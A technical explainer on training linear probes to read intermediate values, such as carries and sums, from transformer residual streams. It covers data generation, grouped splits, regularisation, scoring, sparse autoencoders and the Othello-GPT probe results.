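# Linear probes for intermediate values in transformers: training, control tasks, selectivity, and baselines for sparse autoencoders

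## What a linear probe on the residual stream measures

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen quantity from the internal activations of a neural network, while the network stays fixed. In work on language models, the quantity is often a value that the model may compute on the way to its answer without writing it down, such as the carry in a long addition, a running total or the state of a board game. If the probe predicts the value well on held-out examples, the value is *decodable* from the activations. This does not imply that the model computed the value or that the value affects the model's output.

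### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words, pieces of words, single digits) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers in a model with seven billion parameters. Each layer in a stack then reads these vectors and adds to them. The vector being updated at each token position is called the *residual stream*. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls it the central object of the transformer.

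Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

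Attention and the MLPs only add to the residual stream, so the stream after layer ℓ equals the original token vectors plus all their outputs up to that point. One vector can therefore carry the token's identity, information that attention has copied from earlier tokens, and a partly formed prediction of the next token. Whatever information a probe is trained to read is added to the same vector.

The activations form a grid with one vector for each layer and token position. A 20-token prompt in a 28-layer model gives 20 × 29 = 580 vectors, counting those that enter the first layer. Information moves only upward through the layers and forward through the text, because this kind of language model attends only to the current token and earlier ones.

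### An intermediate value that the model never writes

An *intermediate value* is a quantity that a step-by-step solution passes through between input and answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, built synthetic problems around such values, and Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, took up one of their two-step forms. In one version of it,

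b = d1 + d2, a = k − b,

where every value is a single digit and the question asks for a. With k = 9, d1 = 3 and d2 = 2, the prompt gives "a = 9 − b, b = 3 + 2" and asks for a. The intermediate value b is 5 and the answer is 4.

In most of Kudo and colleagues' experiments, the model writes out its steps, including b. In a format they call implicit, it writes only the answer. The open model Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.8% of the problems in this format, compared with almost all of them when it wrote out the steps. Since the model doesn't write b in the implicit format, any use it makes of b there happens inside the network.

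The order of the text limits where b can be:

| Token | What the model has read by then | Could the state there hold b? |
|---|---|---|
| "9" | k | No |
| "3" | k and d1 | No, though d1 already narrows b to between 3 and 9 |
| "2", the end of b's equation | k, d1, the plus sign and d2 | Yes, and no earlier token could |
| the semicolon, the letter in the question, the question mark, then "a" and "=" of the answer line | the same, and the question | Yes, if attention brings b there, or brings the digits to compute it from |
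| the space before the answer digit | everything | Yes; the model predicts the answer from this state |

Two things in the table complicate the search for b. First, the token "2" is also the first place where the answer could appear, since k came earlier. Because b = k − a, a state that holds k and the answer also determines b. Second, no position has to hold b. Attention can reach back from the last position to all three digits, and the network may map the triple (k, d1, d2) directly to the answer, as if from a memorised table. Merin leaves that possibility open for Qwen2.5-7B. The experiments have to determine whether the network uses b, as a person's written solution would.

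Other studies probe for similar values. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) targets the product 9 in "2 + 3 * 3 =". *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes the carries in column-wise addition among its targets.

### The probe and its formulas

Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the method its name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of image classifiers to see how well that layer's features predicted the image's class. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. To keep the probes from changing the network they were measuring, they blocked the probes' gradients from flowing back into it.

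For a value with a fixed set of classes, such as a digit, the probe is

p = softmax(W h + c).

Here h is the vector at one layer and one position. W has one row of weights per class, so ten rows for a digit, and c holds one constant per class. The score of class j is the dot product of its row with h, plus its constant. Softmax exponentiates the ten scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all ten, which gives ten probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Training chooses W and c to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. This problem is convex, so, as Alain and Bengio note, the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

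For a value treated as a number, the probe is a linear regression,

ŷ = w·h + c,

with a single weight vector w. The usual score is R², the share of the value's variance that the predictions explain on held-out examples.

Whether the probe is a classifier or a regression can change the result. Earlier studies that Merin reviews found that models encode numbers partly along a line and partly in periodic features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. If the ten digits are points spaced evenly around a circle, a linear classifier can separate all ten, because each point lies furthest out in its own direction. A linear regression cannot recover their values exactly, because no single direction puts the points in order from 0 to 9 at even steps.

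The logit lens is another way to look for b, and it requires no training. It applies the model's own output mapping to the residual stream of an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* applied it to 4,401 correctly answered prompts and looked for the intermediate result among the top ten tokens. It then added a linear probe at each layer, because a model can hold a value that does not appear among those tokens. A carry is a likely example, since the model never has to output it as a word. A probe can find such values, but it has to be trained, so its accuracy may partly reflect what the probe itself learned.

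### Why the probe should be simple

Alain and Bengio found that linear probes did better on deeper layers, even though deeper layers cannot contain more information about the input. If a network turns X into Y and Y into Z, then Z contains at most as much information about X as Y does (the data processing inequality, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)). In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 at the last block, because the deeper layers held the information in a form that a linear classifier could use. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the raw bytes of the file. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture.

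A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a value is, which is narrower than whether the information is present. (In a transformer, the inequality holds for all positions of a layer taken together. A single position can gain information from one layer to the next because attention brings it in from other positions.) For example, once attention has copied d1 to the position of d2, the state there may determine b completely even though nothing has added the two digits. A probe with hidden layers could do the addition itself and predict b with perfect accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information about its input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

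Another argument for linear probes is that attention heads and MLPs take in the residual stream through matrix multiplications. Apart from the normalisation step, a value that a linear probe can pick out is therefore in a form that the next layer could pick out too, though it may not do so. A low probe score, however, is weak evidence that a value is missing. Hewitt and Liang note the argument for more complex probes, that a network may encode useful properties non-linearly. Merin reports that probes trained on ordinary prompts read even a digit from the question with an accuracy of at most 0.52 after 45,000 training questions, although the digit was demonstrably present in the state at the last prompt token.

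### Readable, computed, used

Most disputes about probing come from confusing three questions: whether a probe can decode an intermediate value, whether the network computed that value, and whether the network uses it.

A linear probe's held-out accuracy is evidence about whether a value can be read from the residual stream. It should be compared with the same probe's accuracy on a control task, where the labels are random and there is no real relation to find.

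Accuracy alone is weak evidence that the model computes b, because b is a function of digits in the prompt. It is more useful to compare the probe on the activations with a probe that sees only the inputs, or with the same probe on a network with random weights. One can also change the operation. If the plus sign in b's equation becomes a minus, a computed b must change from d1 + d2 to d1 − d2, while copies of the two digits stay the same.

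Only an intervention can test whether the model uses a value, by changing the activation and checking whether the answer changes. The result can differ between positions where a probe reads the value equally well. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) studied models that take both images and text. An intermediate entity (a state or a country) was readable both at the name of a city and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city name redirected the answer more often.

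Researchers disagree about how much a probe's accuracy shows on its own. Kudo and colleagues interpret high accuracy at a position as a sign that the model has already computed the value there, and they back their conclusions with interventions. Merin objects that we would expect the same accuracy if the state held the inputs. The objection seems right for a sub-answer like b, because the probe's score doesn't distinguish the two cases. Barez and colleagues likewise class probing as correlational evidence, which is useful for locating information but can't support a claim about mechanism without interventions.

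### Activation patching

Activation patching is the most common intervention. The researcher runs the model on one problem and stores its internal states, then runs it on a second problem and replaces the state at a chosen layer and position with the stored one. Suppose the second problem is the one above, with the answer 4, and the first has b = 3 + 1, so that its answer is 5. If the patched model outputs 5, the state at that place affects the answer. If it still outputs 4, either the answer does not depend on that state or other positions supply the same information. A change to 5 can also have more than one explanation, because patching the whole vector at the last digit of b's equation copies the digit 1 as well as b, if b is there, and either could have changed the answer. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states carry mixed information. More precise versions of the method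 replace only the part of the state that lies along the directions representing b.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe begins with a value that the researcher has chosen and labelled. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) begins without labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + c,

where the directions v are the same for every input and almost all of the strengths f are zero on any given one. One dictionary entry, together with its strength on a given input, is an *SAE latent*. The motivation is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, apparently because networks represent more features than they have neurons, and a larger dictionary might pull these apart. To look for b, a researcher would train the SAE first and then check whether some latent is active just when b = 5.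 Finding one would be more surprising than a successful probe, since no label steered the training toward b. But it would still be evidence about reading, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features SAEs extract may be non-causal or illusory.

### Where a high score can come from

Suppose a probe at the end of the equation that defines b predicts b with 95% accuracy. The network may have added the digits and stored the sum in a form that a linear map can read, which is what the researcher hopes happened.

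The probe may also have learned the sums itself. Only 55 ordered pairs of digits have a single-digit sum, and a probe with ten rows of several thousand weights has more than enough capacity to store a table of that size, provided the state encodes which pair is present. Kudo and colleagues guard against this by excluding the expressions in the test problems from the training problems, so if 1 + 2 appears in training, it does not appear in the test.

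The score may also come from the inputs, with little help from anything the network learned. In Alain and Bengio's small network for recognising handwritten digits, random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports a similar result for a transformer, where the intermediate values of an arithmetic formula were substantially decodable at initialisation. The problem is worse for a sum such as b, because addition is itself linear. If the state holds d1 along one direction and d2 along another, the regression w·h + c can add them and return b exactly, even if the network has only copied the two digits.

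## How to train a probe for every layer and token position

To train the probes, a researcher writes a program that generates problems and their intermediate values, runs the model on the problems, stores the activations, and fits one probe for each layer and token position. Most of the details of this procedure are meant to prevent misleading scores. A score can be too high because a test sum also appeared in the probe's training data, or too low because fitting stopped too early.

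The outline below uses a larger version of the two-step problem a = k − b, b = d1 + d2, where d1 and d2 lie between 0 and 49 and k lies between 100 and 199. The probe's target is the last digit of b. For example, in "a = 150 − b, b = 27 + 16", b is 43, the target is 3 and the answer is 107.

```
# 1. Generate problems with their intermediate values
repeat N times:
    d1, d2 = random whole numbers from 0 to 49
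    k      = random whole number from 100 to 199
    b      = d1 + d2
    store: prompt, answer = k - b, label = last digit of b,
           group = the pair {d1, d2} in either order,
           token index of each role: k, d1, d2, "?", "=", last

# 2. Keep the problems that the model solves
keep those where model(prompt) == answer

# 3. Cache the activations
for each problem, layer and role:
    H[layer, role] = residual stream after that block, at that token

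# 4. Fit and score one probe per layer and role
divide the groups into 5 folds
for each fold, layer and role:
    train   = the other 4 folds
    Z       = H[layer, role], standardised with train's mean and SD
    penalty = best value in cross-validation inside train, by group
    fit the probe on train and predict the labels of the held-out fold
score[layer, role] = accuracy over all held-out predictions
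```

### Generating the problems

The program has to output every intermediate value, because these values are the probe's labels. For column-wise addition they follow from a short recursion. If x and y are the digits of the two numbers in column i, and c is the carry coming in from the right, then

r(i) = x(i) + y(i) + c(i)

result digit = r(i) mod 10

c(i+1) = ⌊r(i) / 10⌋.

In 27 + 16, the units digits add up to 13, so the answer's units digit is 3 and the 1 is carried to the tens column. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* applied this rule to each column in turn to record the carry into and out of it. It also balanced the generated problems by their number of carries.

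Such problems can also come from outside arithmetic. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small models to track running states such as the nesting depth of a string of brackets. The depth rises by one at an opening bracket and falls by one at a closing bracket, and Jiang checked the generator's labels against this rule at 17,844 positions without finding an error. This check is worthwhile because a labelling bug produces the same low score as a value that the model doesn't hold. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, generated sentences from an artificial grammar, so the hidden symbols behind each sentence are known too. However, the same few tokens can come from different rules in that grammar, so a probe can't be expected to recover a hidden symbol at a position where the text so far doesn't determine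 it.

The way the program draws its numbers also matters. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers from scratch on additions with sums up to 999. They drew each sum uniformly from 0 to 999, then split it into two operands. Drawing uniformly from all valid operand pairs would have made large sums much more common than small ones, because more pairs add up to them.

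Even when labels are balanced, a probe can partly predict them from tokens that don't determine them. In the single-digit version of the problem, the answer a = k − b has to be a digit, so b can't exceed k. Suppose the program draws b evenly from 0 to 9, then k from b to 9 and d1 from 0 to b. A probe that reads k and guesses that b = k is right 29% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. At the next digit, the best guess from k and d1 is right 35% of the time. The model has not read d2 at either point, so it can't have computed b.

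The single-digit version also has only 220 distinct problems, and b = 0 arises only from 0 + 0, so you can't train the probe on one sum that gives zero and test it on another. The ranges in the outline avoid both drawbacks. For any k and d1, each of the ten possible last digits of b is equally likely and comes from 250 ordered pairs of operands.

### Keeping the problems that the model solves

If the model's answer is wrong, the network may have computed some value other than b, or none at all. In that case, the generator's label doesn't match what the network computed, and a low probe score could reflect the model's errors. For Qwen2.5-7B in Kudo and colleagues' implicit format, more than a fifth of the labels would be doubtful for this reason.

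However, filtering changes the mix of problems. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* kept only the problems on which the model finished its written reasoning within a token limit, whether or not its answer was right. For the final version of the model, this left all 64 two-digit training problems, but only 44 of the 64 four-digit problems and 17 of the 64 six-digit problems.

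Keeping only the problems the model answers correctly can also make an intermediate value predictable from earlier tokens again, even if the generator was designed to prevent this. Suppose the model fails mostly on sums with a carry. When d1 ends in 9, the sum avoids a carry only if d2 ends in 0, so in most of the remaining problems where d1 ends in 9, b also ends in 9. The researcher should therefore recompute the class frequencies and the best guess from the earlier tokens after filtering. Reporting how many problems the filter removed and scoring them separately also helps.

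### Finding the same position in every prompt

Prompts differ in length, so token 12 may be d2 in one prompt and the plus sign in the next. A probe trained on token 12 would learn from a mixture of unrelated states. The outline avoids this by storing the index of each role when it writes the prompt. The same idea applies to text the model generates. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* took states at the first and last tokens of the written reasoning and at one third and two thirds of its length, although these fractions identify only a rough stage of the reasoning, not a particular step.

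Roles depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues list Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 among the models that encode a number such as 578 as one token, and Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 among those that use one token per digit. If the answer is 578, a model that encodes it as one token has to compute all three digits before it outputs anything. A model that uses one token per digit can output the 5 first and compute the rest later, so a probe placed before the answer may find only the first digit. Comparing two models at the same position can therefore mean comparing different tasks. In the outline, the role d2 means the last token of that number, which works under both schemes and is the earliest position where the model has processed all of b's equation.

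A token can also contain the label. If the target is a digit of the final answer and the model has already written that digit, a probe at that token only needs to identify the token. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* left out such probes for this reason, but kept the carry probes at the same tokens because the carry is not the digit written there.

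The outline fits a separate probe for each position. Jiang fitted one probe per layer and shared it across all positions, so that a later intervention would remove the same direction everywhere. Sharing gives each probe far more examples, but it works only if the network stores the value in the same form at each position. For an intermediate value that first becomes available partway through the prompt, separate probes are safer by default. A shared probe would mix positions that can hold the value with positions that can't, and the difference between them wouldn't show in its average score.

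### Which tensor to read

Each probe takes as input the residual stream immediately after a block adds its output and before the model's final normalisation. Software libraries sometimes return a different tensor without warning.

Jiang describes two ways to misread the library's list of hidden states for GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models. The list contains the residual stream before each block, followed by one entry taken after the final normalisation. Index 0 is therefore the stream before any block has run, and a researcher who takes it for the first block's output will be off by one block throughout. The last entry is a rescaled vector, and the list omits the unnormalised stream after the last block. Jiang had to drop one comparison at the last block of Pythia-160M because the probe had read the normalised vector while the intervention changed the unnormalised one.

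The other case is Mamba, a type of language model that updates a running state instead of using attention. A Mamba block returns its output and the residual stream as two separate tensors. The returned stream does not include that output, so the correct tensor is the sum of the two. A researcher who stores only the second tensor gets the residual stream from one block earlier. Jiang measured this error as the length of the difference between the stored and true vectors, relative to the length of the true vector. It was 0.31 in the middle of the network and above 0.90 at both ends.

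For this reason Jiang captured the stream after each block with a forward hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network produces output, instead of using the library's list. Jiang later used the same code to write the interventions. A simple test of any such setup is to apply the final normalisation and the output mapping to the cached state of the last block, which should reproduce the model's real output scores.

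### Splitting by problem

If one problem contributes several states to the data, those states have to be either all in the training set or all in the test set. A random split of the states puts some in each, and the probe can then score well on the test set by recognising the problem.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) show how large this overlap could be. They copied the state at each token of a model's written reasoning into a prompt that asked for the answer alone. They labelled each state by whether the model then answered correctly, and trained probes to predict the label. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 1.77 million states per layer from only 9,120 questions. States from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so they assigned whole questions to five folds and tested each probe only on the fold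 it had not trained on. Jiang took the same precaution by splitting the sequences 80/20 before separating them into positions.

Different arithmetic prompts can also share the same sum. For example, "a = 150 − b, b = 27 + 16" and "a = 122 − b, b = 16 + 27" both add 16 and 27, so a probe that has memorized the label for that pair gets both right. The outline therefore groups prompts by operand pair, ignoring order.

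The right grouping depends on the claim. To show that the probe works across wordings, a researcher should hold out whole templates, so that the test prompts use sentence patterns absent from training. A claim that it works for larger numbers requires holding out a range of numbers instead. The stricter split usually gives the lower score, and the gap between the two scores estimates how much of the higher one came from familiar material.

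### Standardising the activations

Before fitting, the researcher subtracts the mean from each of the 4,096 dimensions and divides by that dimension's standard deviation. According to Mehrafarin and Konstas, this makes the penalty on the probe's weights apply equally to all dimensions and prevents a few dimensions with very large variance from dominating the fit. The researcher computes the means and standard deviations from the training data alone, because otherwise information about the test states would leak into the fit.

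If a probe is trained on standardised activations, its weights w apply to the standardised vector. In the original residual stream, the same probe has weights w/σ, where each weight is divided by the standard deviation of its dimension. An intervention that uses w instead of w/σ changes a different direction from the one the probe was scored on. Dividing by σ also enlarges the weights of dimensions that hardly vary. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned to track parity (whether a string has had an odd or even number of ones so far), the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one.

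Even the correctly converted weights may not point along the difference between the classes. Suppose one dimension holds the value plus some noise and a second holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, although the second contains no information about the value. Mehrafarin and Konstas found this kind of gap in their probes. The median cosine between the weights and the vector computed from them to describe how the states differ was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 1 would mean the same direction. Changing the training questions also changed the weights more than it changed the difference between the class means. Someone who needs a direction as well as a score should therefore also compute the difference of the means.

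Some researchers first reduce the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. With 256 components instead of 4,096 dimensions, a ten-class probe has 2,570 parameters and fits much faster. But PCA ignores the labels, so it may discard a carry that accounts for very little of the variance. Jiang's parity model is a reason for caution, because the probe was about 98% accurate. If PCA is necessary for speed, researchers should fit it on the training data and repeat a few probes without it.

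### The penalty on the weights

A probe with thousands of weights and a few thousand examples fits its training data too closely unless something restrains it. The usual restraint is an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the average training loss:

minimise (1/n) Σ −log p + (α/2) ‖W‖².

A larger α makes the weights smaller. Many programs instead take the inverse strength, C = 1/(αn), where n is the number of training examples, so the same C gives a smaller α when there is more data. Jiang and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* both used C = 1. Jiang chose it on a fit with 64,000 examples, where α is about 0.000016. The other study had 192 training problems, so its α is about 0.005, over 300 times as large.

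A poor choice of regularization strength can make a layer seem to hold a value weakly when the value is easy to read. When Jiang set C to 1/n (equivalent to α = 1), the probe's accuracy at one layer fell from 0.978 to 0.418.

The most careful way to choose α is nested cross-validation, which Mehrafarin and Konstas used. For each outer fold, they set the test questions aside so that these played no role in the choice, and divided the rest into four parts. They tried eight values of α from 10⁻⁴ to 10³, each time training the probe on three parts and scoring it on the fourth, and then refitted it on all four parts with the best value. This takes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 fits for one outer fold, 165 for all five, and 31,680 for a table of 192 probes, which may be too many.

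It takes less compute to fix α in advance, or to choose it on the hardest layer and position and use it everywhere, as Jiang did. Both are acceptable if the researcher makes the choice without looking at test scores. However, one penalty may suit some layers better than others, so scores can rise or fall across layers for reasons unrelated to the network. A quick way to check for this is to repeat one column of the table with penalties ten times larger and ten times smaller.

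Each probe also has to be trained until it converges. Stopping the optimiser early gives a worse fit than the best solution, and the number of steps needed can vary from layer to layer. Jiang allowed up to 10,000 iterations, recorded how many each fit used, and marked a result as failed if any layer had not converged. Mehrafarin and Konstas stopped only when no component of the gradient exceeded 10⁻⁶.

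### Scoring classes

For a value with separate classes, such as a digit, the natural score is accuracy on held-out problems. It has to be compared with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. When the classes are uneven, a probe can have high accuracy without ever recognising the rare ones. Balanced accuracy avoids this by computing accuracy within each class and averaging the results. In a side experiment, Jiang counted open brackets in real Python code, where only 7 of 16 possible counts occurred and the larger ones were rare. Accuracy and balanced accuracy differed by as much as 0.55.

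For a two-class value such as a carry, another option is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random example with a carry higher than a random example without one. Guessing gives 0.5 however uneven the classes are. Mehrafarin and Konstas used AUROC because on average only 17% of the states in Llama 3.1 8B belonged to the positive class.

When classes are uneven, the probe can lower its loss by favouring the common class. The researcher can balance the classes in the generator, give rare classes more weight in the loss, or discard examples of the common class. Mehrafarin and Konstas discarded examples until the training classes were equal, but scored the probe on all held-out states in their natural proportions. Balancing the test set too would have scored the probe on a mix of states that the model doesn't produce.

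### Scoring numbers and periodic values

The formula for a regression probe's R² is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

On held-out data, R² can be negative, which means the probe does worse than always predicting the mean. A high R² can also mislead, because large errors dominate it. In the problem from the outline, b runs from 0 to 98. A probe that recovered only the tens digit, and always predicted the middle of that range of ten, would reach an R² of about 0.98 with no information about the last digit. A separate classifier for each digit is a better test of whether the model has computed b exactly.

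For digits arranged around a circle, where an ordinary regression fits badly, the *circular probe* predicts a point on the circle instead. For a digit v, its targets are

cos(2πv/10) and sin(2πv/10),

and a linear regression with two outputs predicts both. The digit whose angle is closest to that of the predicted point is the prediction. For v = 3 the angle is 108° and the target is (−0.31, 0.95). If the regression returns (−0.20, 0.70), the angle is 106°, which is closest to 108°, so the probe predicts 3. With a width of 4,096, this probe has 8,194 parameters, a fifth of what a ten-class classifier has.

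The period is part of the hypothesis because it determines which digits the probe can tell apart. A period of 10 separates all ten digits, a period of 5 puts 1 and 6 at the same point, and a period of 2 distinguishes only odd from even. A researcher who suspects several periods should fit one probe for each.

A circular probe is a restricted linear classifier. Choosing the digit with the nearest angle is the same as choosing the digit j with the highest score x cos θ + y sin θ, where (x, y) is the predicted point and θ is the angle of j. Since x and y are linear in the activations, so is the score. The restriction is that all ten rows of weights are combinations of the same two vectors. If the circular probe succeeds, some linear classifier does too, but a linear classifier can succeed where the circular probe fails.

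Baeumel and colleagues found that circular probes failed to recover the digits of the sum in models that read and wrote whole numbers as single tokens, although these models solved the task fairly well and linear classifiers could read the digits by the last layer. They concluded that these models did not store the digits in a circular form, which seems right. This is a reason to run the linear classifier first, then use the circular probe to test how the network arranges a digit that is known to be readable.

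### A worked example with 192 probes

Take a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096, which is the shape of Olmo-3-7B, the model in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. With the six roles in the outline there are 32 × 6 = 192 combinations of layer and position, so 192 probes. Each has ten rows of 4,096 weights and ten constants:

10 × 4,096 + 10 = 40,970 parameters.

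One prompt gives 192 vectors, or 786,432 numbers, which take up about 1.6 MB at two bytes each. 5,000 prompts take up 7.9 GB. Each fit needs only the vectors for its own layer and position, so fitting one probe takes little memory.

With 5,000 prompts and five folds, each probe trains on about 4,000 prompts, or 400 for each digit, and is tested on the other 1,000. That is a reasonable starting point but not a large sample. A linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can in general fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, so high training accuracy is not evidence that the activations encode the digit. To see whether 4,000 prompts are enough, the researcher can fit the same probe on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. If held-out accuracy is still rising at 4,000, a low score may only mean too little data.

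*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports an average accuracy between 19% and 23% for its ten-class probes for the digits of the sum, below the majority baseline of 25%. But the probes had at most 192 training problems. Only the six-digit problems have a hundred-thousands column, so the final version of the model supplied just 17 training examples for that column. The scores can't show whether the model didn't hold those digits in linear form or the probes had too few examples to find them. A large training set is no guarantee either, as Merin's probes showed.

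The scores go into a table with one row per layer and one column per role. In the layout below, s is the held-out accuracy of one probe.

| | k | d1 | d2 | "?" | "=" | last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess from the numbers read so far | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 1 | s(1, k) | s(1, d1) | s(1, d2) | s(1, ?) | s(1, =) | s(1, last) |
| Layer 2 | s(2, k) | s(2, d1) | s(2, d2) | s(2, ?) | s(2, =) | s(2, last) |
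| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Layer 32 | s(32, k) | s(32, d1) | s(32, d2) | s(32, ?) | s(32, =) | s(32, last) |

The first row comes from the generator and needs no model. With it, the first two columns test the whole procedure, because the model has not read d2 at those positions and no probe there should beat 10% except by chance. If one does, the cause is probably a wrong token index, a leak between training and test, or the filter for correct answers. An extra row for the token vectors before the first layer provides another test, because the vector for d2 contains nothing about d1 at that stage and the score should again be 10%.

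### Choosing a layer and giving intervals

The highest accuracy in the table tends to overestimate how well the best probe works. Suppose the value is unreadable everywhere and all 192 probes perform at chance. With 1,000 test problems, each probe's accuracy varies around 10% with a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the highest of 192 independent results would be close to 12.6%. With 116 test problems, the number left for the final version of the model in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the highest would be between 17% and 18%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always upwards.

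A researcher can avoid this by choosing the layer on validation problems and reporting its accuracy on separate test problems, or by reporting every layer instead of choosing one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports every layer, which is better when the question is where a value becomes readable. A later intervention needs a specific layer, which has to be chosen on validation data.

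Several layers can also tie for the highest accuracy. In Jiang's bracket task, probes reached an accuracy of 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers in every type of model, so the "best" layer depended on tiny differences between training runs. For one small model, some runs picked the third layer and others the fourth. Interventions at these two layers had different effects, so averaging over the runs would have made the model look unstable. Jiang therefore took the shallowest layer within 0.5 points of the maximum. Any fixed rule removes the arbitrary choice, and this one also shows roughly where the value first becomes fully readable.

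Confidence intervals should reflect whatever could have turned out differently, which for a single pretrained model is mainly the sample of problems. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws problems at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recomputes the accuracy, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each draw has to take a whole problem, or a whole group where several prompts share a sum. Drawing single states would treat the correlated states from one problem as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

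When researchers train the model themselves, the training run is another source of variation, often a larger one. Baeumel and colleagues fitted their probes on five trained models per condition and reported the mean and standard deviation. Jiang used four training runs. Refitting only the probe with a new random seed adds little information, since a penalised linear probe that has converged reaches the same solution from any starting point.

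## What probe accuracy across layers and positions has shown

Researchers have published tables of probe scores for board games, addition, multiplication, modular arithmetic and artificial grammars. In most of these tables, probes recover some intermediate value well above chance. How much one can conclude from such a score depends on the label chosen and on what the score is compared with.

### The Othello board under two sets of labels

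The best-known case is a transformer trained on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet on unseen games the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, which it could achieve by keeping track of the board.

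The search for the board used probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong after five of the eight layers.

| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear, trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
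| One hidden layer, untrained | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| One hidden layer, trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. They split the board states at random instead of by game, which can inflate scores, but probes on the untrained network did not score as well with the same split.

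A probe that identified every occupied square but assigned the colours at random would get about 27% of all squares wrong, because each move adds one disc to the four at the start and so, on average, slightly more than half of the squares are occupied. Whether a square is occupied depends only on whether someone has played there, which is a linear function of the moves. The linear probes on the untrained network had roughly this error. The best linear probe on the trained network had an error of 20.4%, the same as a probe that identified every occupied square and got 62% of their colours right.

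*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a transformer trained on Othello games represents the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached high accuracy by layer 4 on 1,000 held-out games.

Once the move number is known, labelling discs "black" or "white" gives the same information as labelling them "mine" or "yours", but a linear probe can't convert one set of labels into the other. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 at odd-numbered moves, when black is "mine", and −1 at even-numbered ones. A disc is black when m × p = +1. If the state holds m along one direction and p along another, a linear probe can read either value but can't multiply them. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which probably explains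 why the non-linear probes succeeded.

The failure also depended on pooling the states from all moves. Because p is constant at any given move number, a separate linear probe for each move should have been able to read the colours. Before concluding that a network does not represent a value, researchers should try other natural labels for it and fit probes to single positions. Trying many labels and keeping the best biases the score upwards, just as choosing the best layer does, so the final score should come from fresh data.

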